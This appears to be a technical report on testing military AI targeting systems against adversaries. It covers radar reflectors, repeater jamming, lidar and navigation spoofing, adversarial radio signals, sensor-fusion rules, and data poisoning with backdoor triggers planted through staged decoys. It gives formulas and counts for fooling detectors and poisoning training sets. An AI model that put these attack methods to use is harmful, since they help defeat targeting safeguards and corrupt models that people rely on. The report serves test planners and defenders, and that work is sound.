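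Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many vehicles. By the bound applied earlier to the patch photographs, testers would need about 600 different civilian lorries with no false detections to claim a rate below 0.5 per cent. Telling 0.5 per cent from 2 per cent would take about 860 lorries under each condition. No test range has that many, but testers could use recorded drone video of ordinary traffic.

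Testers should use a smaller, staged trial for marked vehicles. They should film the same civilian lorries plain, painted green, with a military symbol, with a pattern computed on surrogate models, and with a random pattern of the same size. About a dozen lorries under each condition should be enough to detect a marking that raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 40 per cent. The rate for plain lorries shows how often the system makes this mistake by accident, and any increase above it is what the enemy can induce.

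Testing against disguised trucks requires a different procedure. The testers should first record how many disguised trucks the detector finds at its normal threshold. They should then let the developers adjust the system until it finds 80 per cent of them, and run the adjusted system on the recorded traffic. Before accepting the change, the commander should see how many more civilian lorries the adjusted system flags than the original did.

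To test how the system handles protective emblems, the red team could place some military trucks with false red crosses among real ambulances. The results should list the number of ambulances flagged as targets separately from the number of disguised trucks missed. Otherwise, developers could improve the overall result by training the system to ignore the emblem.

The ICRC also recommends retesting whenever a modification changes what the system does. The strike drone's model changes every month, so its testers should rerun the recorded traffic after each update. They should repeat the staged trials less often, or when the enemy starts using a new marking.

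## Attacks through the sensor: jamming, spoofing and reflectors

In an electronic attack, the enemy uses electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive or damage a sensor or the link that carries its data. A jammer drowns out the real signal, while a spoofer sends a false one that the sensor processes as real. A reflector transmits nothing, but it returns a radar's pulses strongly enough to change the radar's picture. Armies used all three against human operators long before they had AI detectors.

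To attack a sensor, the enemy must know its band (the range of wavelengths it receives), its location, and often exactly when it transmits or records. It may be able to learn this without intrusion. Radars emit pulses, so a receiver inside the beam can measure their frequency and timing. Cameras emit nothing, so the enemy has to rely on wrecks and brochures. The entries in the table are judgements.

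| Method | What the enemy sends or places | What it must know about the sensor | Does it need the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner reflector | Metal plates that return the radar's pulse | Rough band and viewing direction | Only to choose the best positions |
| Repeater | Altered copies of the radar's pulse | Waveform, timing and flight path | No |
| Laser dazzling | Light that the camera can record | Its position from moment to moment | No |
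| Lidar spoofing | Laser pulses that imitate reflections | Wavelength, position and firing pattern | Only to choose the best false shape |
| Navigation spoofing | Imitation satellite signals | Signal format and the receiver's rough position | No |
| Computed waveform | A small disturbance added to a radio signal | Band, and the form in which the classifier receives the signal | At least a surrogate |

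### Reflectors and false radar echoes

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar pulse bounces between the plates and returns the way it came. For square plates, the standard formula for the peak strength of the echo is:

σ = 12π × a⁴ ÷ λ²

Here a is the length of a plate's side, λ is the radar's wavelength, and σ is the radar cross section, which expresses the strength of an echo as an area. A reflector one foot (30.5 centimetres) wide has a cross section of about 520 square metres at a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, close to the 500 square metres that Zhang and colleagues give. Doubling the width makes the echo 16 times stronger, so a reflector small enough for a crew to carry can produce a very bright spot.

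To simulate the effect on a detector, the RAND team trained RetinaNet on a public dataset made by pasting radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle into larger radar scenes. They then calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the test pictures. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which is the average precision for each type of vehicle, averaged across the types.

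| Test pictures | Detector | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No reflectors | Original | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | Original | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | Original | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | Retrained on such pictures | 56% |

The researchers also tried every possible position for three reflectors in a few pictures and found that the reflectors worked best bunched near one vehicle. They still consider reflectors a poor tactical choice, because developers can retrain the detector and a bright spot draws attention. A simple program without AI can find the spot and prompt someone to send a camera.

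The score depends on naming each vehicle correctly as well as finding it, so the fall from 57 to 32 per cent isn't the share of vehicles the detector missed. It may have found some of them and given them the wrong type. The simulated echo may also have been too strong, because the researchers calculated it for the Ku band, while the vehicle pictures came from an X-band radar. By the formula above, the same reflector has a cross section of about 330 square metres at the X-band radar's longer wavelength.

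Retraining may create a new weakness. If every reflector in the new training pictures sits on a vehicle, the detector may learn to treat bright spots as vehicles. The enemy could then scatter reflectors over empty fields as decoys. RAND doesn't report how the retrained detector performs on reflectors without vehicles, so anyone repeating the experiment should test that case.

A program can also choose where the reflectors go. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated 30-centimetre reflectors on and around a vehicle. The program adjusted their positions and tilts to make a radar classifier mislabel the vehicle from as many directions as possible. The simulated enemy had the whole model and the radar's technical specifications, but in the main tests it didn't know which direction the radar would look from. The table gives the share of correctly labelled pictures that the classifier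 mislabelled once the reflectors were added.

| Reflectors | Radar's direction | Pictures mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Four, random positions and tilts | Unknown | 7.4% |
| Three, computed | Unknown | 40.7% |
| Four, computed | Unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight, computed | Unknown | 82.2% |
| One, computed | Known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, computed | Known exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The random reflectors were the same size as the computed ones, so computation accounts for about 62 of the 69 points. Knowing the direction also helps the attacker a great deal, and in that respect a satellite is easier to attack than a drone because its orbit is predictable. The 99.2 per cent comes from testing on the same picture the program used to place the reflector, so a real pass would probably give a lower figure. Reflectors computed on one classifier often worked less well on others, although those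 computed on AConvNet, a network designed for radar pictures, fooled the older AlexNet 76.9 per cent of the time.

These rates overstate how well the reflectors would protect a tank. Each picture had one vehicle near its centre, so the classifier never had to find it, and nearly all the possible labels were military vehicles. If reflectors make the classifier label a T-62 tank as a T-72, that counts as a success in the experiment, but a commander would probably attack either tank.

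Nobody has shown the reflector attack working against a real radar. Lemeire and colleagues state that all published physical attacks on radar target recognition have only been simulated. Their own simulation ignores radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. A crew would also have to place each reflector accurately, and do it again whenever the vehicle moved.

A repeater gives the enemy more control. It records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies, and the delay determines how far away the false object appears:

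extra distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A false echo delayed by 10 microseconds appears 1.5 kilometres farther away. *AWSPNet* (2025), a study of radar jamming, lists dense false targets, which fill the radar's display with objects, and "pull-off" jamming. In pull-off jamming, the repeater copies the real echo, then gradually shifts the copy's apparent distance or speed until the radar follows the copy and loses the target.

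Imaging radar is harder to deceive in this way because it combines many pulses sent from different points along its path. To fake a truck, the enemy must produce the right sequence of echoes as the radar moves. Zhang and colleagues say that repeaters need highly accurate tracking of the radar, and they leave an assessment to specialists. They add that an enemy able to do this has little reason to aim only at the AI, because the same false echoes can fool human analysts.

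An enemy may also want to attack a radar's AI, such as the neural network that some radars use to recognise types of jamming. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, computed small disturbances that a jammer could add to its false echoes so that the network misidentifies the jamming. The radar still receives the false targets, but its software may then respond in the wrong way. The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology, assumed that the attacker could send and receive the same signals as the radar and knew the format of the network's input, but had no access to the network itself. They computed the disturbances on surrogate models and allowed for timing errors, noise and shifts in phase (the wave's position in its cycle). Across nine models, their method's average success rate was about 10 per cent above that of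 the best earlier method. They tested it on a simulated radar receiver, without transmitting any signals.

### Lasers, lidar and false positions

A laser can dazzle a camera by flooding its image sensor with light. The enemy has to track a moving drone accurately to hit its lens. A beam that spreads by one milliradian is about 30 centimetres wide at 300 metres, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses it in 15 milliseconds. A wider beam is easier to aim but weaker at the lens. A visible laser would have little effect on the strike drone's thermal camera, which records much longer wavelengths. No published test cited here measures how dazzling affects a target detector outdoors. Testers can start by whiting out part of the recorded video.

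Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture by timing reflected laser pulses, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which researchers relayed a lidar's pulses from another place, so that the sensor recorded points where there was nothing. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), an attacker making a convincing false object has to control the number of points, their distance, and the pattern and shape they form. If the lidar is moving, the attacker also has to keep the false points in step with it.

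The strike drone has no lidar, but DARPA's solicitation says that the ground vehicles in the SABER tests will probably carry lidar and radar as well as cameras and satellite navigation. Researchers have attacked lidar outside the simulator more often than radar, but only at short range:

- For *You Can't See Me* (2022), researchers made real points disappear outdoors from up to 10 metres away, but removed fewer as the distance grew.
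- For *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers used electromagnetic interference instead of laser light against a car moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. They hid objects in more than 80 per cent of attempts, but had to stay within 4 metres.
- For *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers used a device that can follow moving objects at up to 50 metres. They attacked the software that uses lidar to work out a ground vehicle's position.
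- For *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), researchers put a camera and a motor-driven turntable on the laser to keep it on target. They defeated three positioning programs in nearly every real-world trial.

*SLAMSpoof* also shows why a planner shouldn't rank attacks by simulation alone. Adding false points worked better in simulation, but removing real ones worked better outdoors, probably because the attackers struggled to synchronise their pulses with the lidar. Among the printed patches, ground strips had likewise worked better than a roof sheet in simulation. An enemy could wait beside a road for a ground robot to come within 50 metres, but these tests are no evidence that it could attack an aircraft 300 metres away.

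Satellite-navigation receivers are easier to attack from a distance because the real signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A stronger imitation can make a receiver report a false position. In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, but an enemy can still jam them.

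A false position can cause targeting errors without changing the image. The drone may search the wrong road, or find a truck and report it in the wrong place. A false height can also cause errors in software that checks whether objects are the right size. For example, the strike drone's daylight camera records an 8-metre truck as 32 pixels long from a height of 300 metres. If the drone calculates its height as 200 metres, it will also calculate that each pixel covers about 17 centimetres and estimate the truck's length at 5.3 metres. A filter that rejects anything shorter than 6 metres would discard the truck even though the detector had found it. A laser altimeter or a barometer would give the software a second height to compare.

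### Signals computed to fool a listener

Armies also use classifiers on radio signals. A modulation classifier identifies how a signal encodes its data, which helps an interception system or a jammer decide which transmissions to act on. The enemy may want the classifier to misclassify its transmissions while its own receivers can still decode them.

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with real radios in work funded by the US Navy. Computing a new disturbance for every piece of signal would take too long, so they computed one that works on any signal and added it. The computed disturbances reduced the classifier's accuracy substantially, while random noise of the same strength had little effect. They then transmitted signals between two radios 4 to 16 feet (about 1 to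 5 metres) apart, in one test without a direct line of sight. They report that the attack still worked and that the disturbance could come from a separate transmitter, so one drone could hide the transmissions of a swarm.

These conditions strongly favoured the attackers. The researchers joined the two radios' clocks with a cable to prevent a frequency mismatch. The attackers also had the classifier itself, whereas an enemy would need a surrogate. In simulation, the reusable disturbances were no more effective than ordinary noise once the noise level was high enough, and it could easily get that high over several kilometres. Kim (2020) argues in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* that attacks don't work under realistic conditions if they ignore how a signal fades on its way to the receiver. Kim's attacks account for fading,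 but the radio channel was simulated. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) used disturbances with only a hundredth of the signal's power, but tested them on a public dataset.

The listening side can reject signals that look tampered with, a defence discussed in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024). The listener then knows that someone is interfering but still cannot identify the signal. If an army jams only the signals it can identify, it will not jam this one, which is most of what the enemy wanted.

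Zhang and colleagues studied software that identifies a speaker from a list of known voices. In their scenario, American forces use it on enemy speech they have intercepted. The researchers altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed disturbance, nearly inaudible | 70% |
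| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Cutting it by 10 per cent reduced accuracy sharply, though a listener wouldn't notice the difference. The enemy can do this without knowing anything about the model, but the developers could counter it by training the software on recordings at many sampling rates.

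The RAND team concludes that computed attacks did worse than ordinary signal manipulation even in the attacker's best case, but it didn't test the best case. It used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was designed to fool speech-to-text software, against speaker-identification software. The team had avoided the speech-to-text task partly because the attack always succeeded there. In one example, it made the software transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward" without an audible change to the recording. An attack computed against the speaker-identification software would probably have brought accuracy well below 70 per cent.

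The attack is much less useful over a radio. When the team sent clips through a small radio transmitter, even the unaltered ones arrived with too much static for the transcription software. Zhang and colleagues also describe FAKEBOB, a newer method that queries a model. Its developers report 70 to 100 per cent success when they play the sound through a loudspeaker, and 34 to 68 per cent when they transfer it to another model. Zhang and colleagues caution that such tests are typically done in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the loudspeaker. These experiments don't show whether an attack can survive a noisy radio link.

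### Is the weakness in the sensor or the AI?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, digital attacks aside, AI target recognition doesn't appear to add weaknesses to radar that an enemy could exploit in the field. That conclusion is fair for repeaters, which exploit how the radar works. The same holds for dazzling and false navigation signals, because a human looking at the same white screen or wrong map would do no better than the software.

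The reflector experiment fits the claim less well. Retraining restored the detector's score almost completely, so the pictures with reflectors must still have contained enough information to find the vehicles. The original detector failed to use that information, which is a weakness in the model even though the attack came through the sensor. Lemeire and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a model weakness, since random reflectors of the same number and size fooled the classifier in only 7.4 per cent of pictures. The voice recordings also suggest a model weakness, because people could still recognise speech that defeated the software.

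Testers can use the same comparison to find the cause of a failure. They should retrain a copy of the model on data with the interference and test it on new data. If retraining restores some of the lost performance, that part of the loss probably came from a weakness in the original training. The rest may be due to information the sensor never recorded, though a different model might still do better. A trained analyst can also check the raw data.

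Whether jamming or a weakness in the model caused the system to lose a truck doesn't matter to the commander at that moment, but it determines the fix. More training data can't restore a signal that a jammer has drowned out, so the developers would need a filter, a better antenna or another sensor. If the weakness is in the model, retraining may take only days, and buying new hardware would be a waste of money.

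According to its answers to bidders, DARPA lets the SABER red team use electronic warfare to reach an AI system, but only to affect the AI components. That limit is reasonable for a research programme, but a planner who copied it for an operational test might leave out plain jamming. The electronic warfare testers, meanwhile, might check the radio link and never run the detector. The access statement should therefore list every way the enemy can put energy into the system, whichever team tests it.

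### When a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion is the usual defense against these attacks, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to defeat most attacks on a single sensor. How much protection it gives depends on the rule for combining the sensors' data.

Suppose three sensors each find a truck 80 per cent of the time, report a truck in 1 per cent of empty places, and make their mistakes independently. The enemy can either blind one sensor or make it report a truck everywhere.

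| Rule for declaring a target | Trucks found, no interference | Trucks found, one sensor blinded | False alarms, no interference | False alarms, one sensor spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99.2% | 96% | 3% | 100% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 64% | 0.03% | 2% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

No rule is best against both kinds of attack. If the system reports "no target" whenever its sensors disagree, an enemy can hide by blinding only one of them. If any single detection counts, the enemy can flood the system with false alarms through whichever sensor is easiest to spoof. With one of three sensors blinded, even the majority rule finds fewer trucks than a single working sensor would, because both remaining sensors have to agree. The software can avoid this if it detects that a sensor has failed and stops counting its vote. It should easily detect a white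 picture, but may not detect that a navigation receiver is reporting a plausible false position.

Armies often use a wide-area sensor to decide where to send a drone, a practice called cueing, so an attack on that sensor can also reduce what the drone finds. If a radar finds 80 per cent of trucks and a drone then finds 80 per cent of those, together they find 64 per cent. If reflectors cut the radar's share to 40 per cent, the total falls to 32 per cent, although the drone's cameras work as well as before. The drone can't find the trucks the radar missed because nobody sends it to them. It can rule out false echoes, but each one takes a flight to check.

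Real sensors also don't fail independently. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Nobody was attacking the car, but two of its three sensor systems (lidar, radar and camera) failed to identify a woman walking her bicycle across the road, so a majority vote wouldn't have saved her. RAND infers from the accident report that the software relied on each sensor's detections as they arrived instead of combining them. The software also reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded her earlier track, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

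An enemy could exploit a tracker like that without hiding anything. If a truck's label kept changing between "lorry", "bus" and "building", the tracker would keep restarting its track. RAND's Jeep shows that detectors can find a vehicle and still mislabel it. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, and the investigators reported that this would have prevented the crash. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar design for military fusion, in which the software keeps a running list of objects and matches new detections to it regardless of label.

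### Attacks on two sensors at once

Research on self-driving cars has used single objects to attack several kinds of sensor at once. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an object in 2021 that fooled a camera and a lidar together and evaded every fusion detector they tested. In 2024 Li and colleagues used one object against camera, lidar and radar. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor at a time, but the 2021 work had already gone beyond that.

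An attacker may not need to interfere with both sensors. The survey describes an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that spoofed only the lidar and compromised all eight perception programs they tested, including some that also used a camera. The attack relied on the fact that a single camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so false lidar points on the camera's line of sight to a real car appear to match the picture. *AdvMTO* (2026) mentions camera-only patches that defeat camera-lidar fusion, and attacks that misalign the timing of the two sensors' data so that the software combines readings from different moments.

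The evidence for coordinated spoofing is weaker. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that makes a nonexistent car appear to both camera and lidar, using an infrared laser for the camera and false points for the lidar. Fusion should reject a phantom that appears in only one sensor, but here the two phantoms match. The researchers fed the expected outputs of both attacks into the software without building the hardware. Their result supports the claim that the fusion software will accept matching false inputs, but not that an attacker can produce them in the field.

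All of these studies involve cars at close range, and most of the attacks required computation. An army can attack two sensors by simpler means, such as a net with a heat screen or a heated inflatable truck. Both work at the strike drone's search height and need no laser or model. They are a more serious test of this drone's sensor fusion than a 3D-printed object.

### Runs for the strike drone

The testers can start with cheap runs on recorded video. They should blank out the daylight camera, then the thermal one, and each time compare the fused result with the result from the remaining camera alone. If the fused result is worse, the developers should change the fusion rule before anyone pays for flights. The next runs should use conflicting footage, such as a truck that appears in the daylight video but not in the thermal video, and record whether the software reports a target, drops it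 or prompts the operator.

If a radar or another drone tells the drone being tested where to search, the test should include that radar or other drone too. The field trial should then include trucks with reflectors, trucks without reflectors, and reflectors in empty fields, and the testers should count the trucks that the drone was never sent to check.

Broadcasting false navigation signals in the open could endanger aircraft and ships, so testers will usually have to feed them to the receiver through a cable or use a shielded room. The false signals should shift the reported position gradually in some runs and suddenly in others. An operator will probably notice a sudden jump of two kilometres. A drift of a few metres a second is harder to spot, and after a minute it can place a correctly identified truck a few hundred metres from its real position, perhaps where a house stands.

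## Shaping what an opponent photographs and trains on

Jamming and reflectors work only while they are in use. An enemy can have a longer-lasting effect by influencing the pictures its opponent uses to train the next version of the detector. It can do this without breaking into a network, because many of those pictures show the enemy's own trucks. Data shaping means using control of the scene being photographed to make the opponent's training data unrepresentative or misleading.

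An enemy can shape an opponent's data in three ways. Withholding means hiding equipment or signatures (the way an object appears to a sensor) until a war or an offensive begins. Armies already withhold some radar and radio modes in peacetime, and they could do the same with a paint scheme. Misleading means showing the opponent scenes that its analysts will label wrongly, such as convincing decoys. Planting means repeating a chosen feature, such as a white panel on a roof, until the opponent's model links it with a wrong answer and the feature works as a backdoor trigger.

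| Method | What the enemy does | What has to happen on the opponent's side | When the enemy benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Hides the new vehicle, paint or radio mode | The developers have no other pictures or recordings of it | From first use until the next update |
| Misleading | Puts out decoys | Drones photograph the decoys, analysts label them as real, and developers train on them | After the next update |
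| Planting | Repeats a feature in many scenes | The feature enters the training data with a consistent wrong label | Whenever it shows the feature |

DARPA allows for this kind of access in its SABER program. It told bidders that an attacker can poison data through a cyber intrusion and that there could be physical or electronic-warfare equivalents.

Because its opponent selects and labels the pictures, the enemy has to stage more scenes than the number of false labels it wants. Suppose it wants the training data to include 300 pictures of decoys labelled as real trucks. If the developers keep half of the decoy pictures their drones take, and analysts mistake the decoy for a truck in 60 per cent of those, the drones must take 300 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6) = 1,000 pictures. The enemy can build more or better decoys, but it never learns how many false labels it has caused.

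### The retraining cycle

When an enemy changes how its trucks look, the opponent's detector does not adapt until someone observes the new appearance, developers collect pictures of it, analysts label them, developers retrain the model, testers check it, and the army distributes it to its drones.

Zhang and colleagues give a single estimate of the response time for developing a countermeasure, which the table applies to the four middle steps together. The last column gives a judgement about an enemy outside the network.

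| Step | RAND's estimate | What the enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Highly variable | Repaint only a few trucks, or save the paint for an offensive |
| Collect | Days to weeks, for this step and the next three together | Move at night or under nets, and put decoys among the trucks |
| Label | | Build decoys that fool analysts |
| Train | | Nothing |
| Check | | Nothing directly, though its decoys may also be in the test pictures |
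| Distribute | Hours | Change the paint again |

The enemy has most influence over the first three steps. The RAND team compares the problem with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side gained by quickly recognising that the other had defeated a device and replacing it.

Collection can be slow too. If drones pass over 30 repainted trucks a week and get 20 usable pictures of each, the developers need more than three weeks to collect 2,000. Labelling them at a minute each takes about 33 hours of work, which a small team can finish in a day or two.

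The enemy gains most if it changes its appearance faster than the opponent can complete the cycle:

share of time the detector is out of date = delay ÷ time between changes

If the detector's owner takes 10 days to notice a new paint scheme, 14 to develop an update and one to distribute it, the detector is out of date for 25 days after each change. An enemy that repainted its trucks every 60 days would keep the detector out of date 42 per cent of the time, and one that repainted every 25 days would keep it out of date all the time.

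This overstates the enemy's advantage. An out-of-date detector may still find the trucks, as RAND's detectors found the Jeep. The developers also keep their old pictures, so each new paint scheme has to differ from all the earlier ones. Repainting a whole fleet also takes time and labour.

Zhang and colleagues point out that deception can also help the opponent, who can use the false detections to train its model to reject decoys. This is true only if the opponent's analysts recognise the decoys.

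### Which share of the data matters

Suppose that a training set contains 50,000 pictures, of which 2,000 show a new paint scheme. Of those 2,000, 300 show painted decoys that analysts labelled as trucks. The poisoned share can be calculated in two ways:

share of the whole set = 300 ÷ 50,000 = 0.6 per cent

share of the new paint scheme = 300 ÷ 2,000 = 15 per cent

About 15 per cent of the "trucks" in the new paint are decoys, and that share matters more here than the share of bad labels in the whole set. When the detector processes a picture of a truck-shaped object in that paint, its output depends mainly on similar training pictures, and the other 48,000 do little to correct a false label. A developer who tolerates 1 per cent of bad labels across the whole set would still accept this one.

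To predict how the detector will treat the decoys themselves, the planner needs the share of decoy pictures that are falsely labelled. If those 300 are the only pictures of this decoy, the share is 100 per cent, and training doesn't teach the model to tell the decoy from a truck. If the set also contains 300 correctly labelled pictures of the decoy, the share falls to 50 per cent, and the model at least gets conflicting evidence.

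The false examples' share of the whole training set still matters somewhat, because it determines how often they appear during training. If they are very rare, the model may not learn from them at all.

False labels can also corrupt the check. Suppose testers set aside 400 of the new-paint pictures at random before training, and 60 of them show decoys labelled as trucks. One version of the detector finds 80 per cent of the 340 real trucks and ignores every decoy. It matches 272 of the 400 labels, so its measured recall is 68 per cent. Another version finds the same trucks but also marks all 60 decoys as trucks, so its measured recall is 83 per cent. Going by recall, the testers would choose the worse detector. They can avoid this by using pictures whose contents they know for certain, such as pictures of their own captured trucks and replica decoys.

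Reviewers who inspect 20 of the new-paint pictures have a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one false label, compared with 45 per cent if they inspect 100 pictures drawn at random from the whole set. But they may not recognise a mislabelled decoy when they see it, because a good one may fool them as it fooled the first analyst.

### Experiments with ordinary objects as triggers

The clearest demonstration of a physical trigger used a T-shirt that cost about $3.50. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to make a detector miss anyone wearing a blue shirt with a cartoon bear on it. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions, and drew a box around every person except the one in blue. They then trained several detectors on 502 of these pictures mixed with about 14,000 ordinary ones, a poisoned share of about 3 per cent.

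They then filmed people who did not appear in the training pictures. Outdoors, at distances of up to 7 metres, three detectors missed the person in the blue shirt in 98 to 99 per cent of frames on average. The detectors still found people wearing the shirt in other colours, and they found the wearer when he turned round and hid the bear. They also performed normally on ordinary pictures. The poisoned YOLOv3 had an average precision of 86.1 across all types of object, compared with 86.2 for a clean one, so a normal acceptance test would not have revealed the poisoning.

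Faster R-CNN mostly resisted, usually missing the wearer in fewer than 5 per cent of frames. Changing the training procedure as well raised the share to as much as 94 per cent, but an enemy in the field can't do that.

The backdoor attack in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) succeeded 58 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, 78 per cent with 2 per cent, and 85 per cent with 5 per cent. Poisoning more than 5 per cent added little. The trigger was a picture of a face, which the researchers also printed on a T-shirt and filmed in a corridor and on a rooftop.

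A test with military vehicles gave much weaker results. At the Dutch research institute TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025, *AutoDetect*) collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small coloured patch into the corner of some of the training pictures and changed every label in those pictures to "military truck", to try to make the detector call anything a military truck whenever the patch appeared. The table gives their ranges across nine patch sizes with the detector YOLOv10, alongside the other two experiments. Ordinary performance is measured by average precision for the first two experiments and by F1, which combines precision and recall, for the third.

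| Experiment | Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, outdoors | About 3% | 98–99% | No loss |
| *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* | 1% to 10% | 58% to 86% | Falls by less than 2 points |
| Liezenga and colleagues | 20% | 5–10% | Falls from 95 to 88–92 |
| Liezenga and colleagues | 30% | 17–39% | Falls to 80–86 |
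| Liezenga and colleagues | 40% | 37–50% | Falls to 65–77 |

These success rates may overstate the patch's effect. The poisoned detectors often misclassified cars and tanks as military trucks without the patch, sometimes as often as with it. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the false training labels probably did more harm than the patch, and that a manual inspection or a test on correctly labelled pictures could reveal the problem.

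There are several likely reasons why 3 per cent worked in one experiment and 20 per cent failed in another. The shirt was on the person whose box was missing, while the patch was in a corner, away from the vehicles. Ma and colleagues also gave correct labels to everyone else in their pictures, including people in the same shirt in other colours, so the detector could learn exactly which feature mattered. The military set was also small, so 20 per cent of it was fewer than 300 pictures. Planners therefore shouldn't treat any single percentage as a safe limit.

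The two T-shirt studies filmed people from close by, and Ma and colleagues found that distance and lighting mattered most because they affect how clearly the camera records the logo. These studies did not test a trigger from above. At the strike drone's search height, a truck's roof is only 10 pixels wide, so a logo would be too blurred to recognize. A plain panel covering the whole roof could still be visible.

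### Getting the wrong label without writing it

An enemy that can only stage scenes has a harder task than these researchers, who wrote the false labels themselves. Some attacks on image classifiers leave every label correct, but Liezenga and colleagues note that these rely on subtle changes to the picture files, which they consider unrealistic against a military developer with strict cybersecurity. *TransCAB* (2022) applies a correct-label attack to object detection, again with a T-shirt as the trigger. This is closer to the enemy's position, but the attacker still supplies pictures instead of staging scenes for someone else to photograph.

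The enemy might instead use scenes that analysts label correctly. For example, it could put white roof panels on crude decoys but not on its trucks. If analysts mark the decoys as fakes, the model may learn that a white panel means "not a truck". The enemy could then put the panels on real trucks. None of the experiments described here tested this method, and it could easily fail. The model might reject the decoys because of their poor shape and ignore the panels, or it might learn that a panel matters only on an object that looks like a bad copy.

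A trigger has to be rare in the opponent's other pictures. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used mud and traffic cones as triggers to attack software that finds road lanes, with poisoned examples making up about 1 per cent of the data. None of the clean pictures contained mud-like marks, and only 129 contained cone-like shapes. Mud would be a poor trigger on military trucks, since developers have many correctly labelled pictures of muddy trucks.

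*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that triggers that are harder for people to see are often less likely to survive physical changes such as scaling and rotation. An enemy in the field would therefore probably need a trigger that a careful analyst could spot. The survey also describes software that searches large image collections for objects that happen to appear together often enough to act as triggers. Developers could run such a search on their own data to find suspicious regularities, whether or not an enemy planted them.

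Liezenga and colleagues built a different defence by training a program called an autoencoder to compress ordinary pictures and redraw them. It redraws an unfamiliar patch badly, so a large error in one part of a picture suggests tampering. On the military pictures, the program gave a poisoned picture a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 94 per cent of the time when the patch was 25 pixels wide in a 320-pixel picture. On a larger civilian set, it did no better than chance when the patch was 10 pixels wide, which is the most that a mark on a truck roof could fill in the strike drone's pictures. The researchers also don't expect it to work on poisoning that uses no patch. Checking which labels go with which visible features is therefore likely to help more against a tarpaulin or a roof panel.

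### Poisoning compared with evasion

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps University, compares how much an attacker must change to fool a model by poisoning and by evasion. The simulated data were points on a flat surface, each belonging to one of two clusters. The model was linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight line between the clusters and classifies a new point by the side it falls on.

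Strom made a model misclassify a chosen target point in two ways. For evasion, he moved the target just far enough to cross the model's decision boundary. For poisoning, he left the target unchanged and altered a single training point to shift the boundary. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning change was on average 164.9 times as large as the evasion change. Poisoning also left the model with only 77.5 per cent of its original accuracy, which a developer would probably notice.

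Much of the gap probably comes from averaging. This kind of model places its line using the average position of each cluster. An attacker who controls one of 100 points must move it 100 units to shift their average by one unit. If averaging is the cause, the ratio of 164.9 depends on how many training points there were and how many the attacker could change. It is not a reliable guide to neural networks trained on photographs. Strom also attacked a second kind of model, a support vector machine, but those attacks worked inconsistently and gave no usable comparison.

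Strom's attacker knew the model and all the training data. He found that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage, and that small approximations threw off the calculated attacks. A wartime enemy has to guess far more, so it would need to aim for a crude effect with a wide margin for error.

Once a backdoor is in place, the object that triggers it needs no computed pattern and can be something every soldier already owns. The thesis did not measure this advantage of poisoning. Ma and colleagues compare their ordinary shirt with earlier shirts and boards printed with computed patterns, which hid people in 17 to 50 per cent of outdoor tests. The groups used different videos, so the comparison is rough. The enemy also has to do the difficult part, poisoning the training data, months earlier and cannot confirm that it worked until the new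 model is in use.

It could then test the trigger on a few trucks. A large effect would show up after about a dozen overflights of each kind, as in the earlier example with nets.

### Museum bombers and other sources

Withholding pictures works only if the opponent can't get them elsewhere. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* relays a claim that Ukraine prepared for Operation Spider's Web, its attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, by training targeting software on Soviet-era bombers in a museum at Poltava. Russia still flies the same types, so it couldn't have kept their appearance secret.

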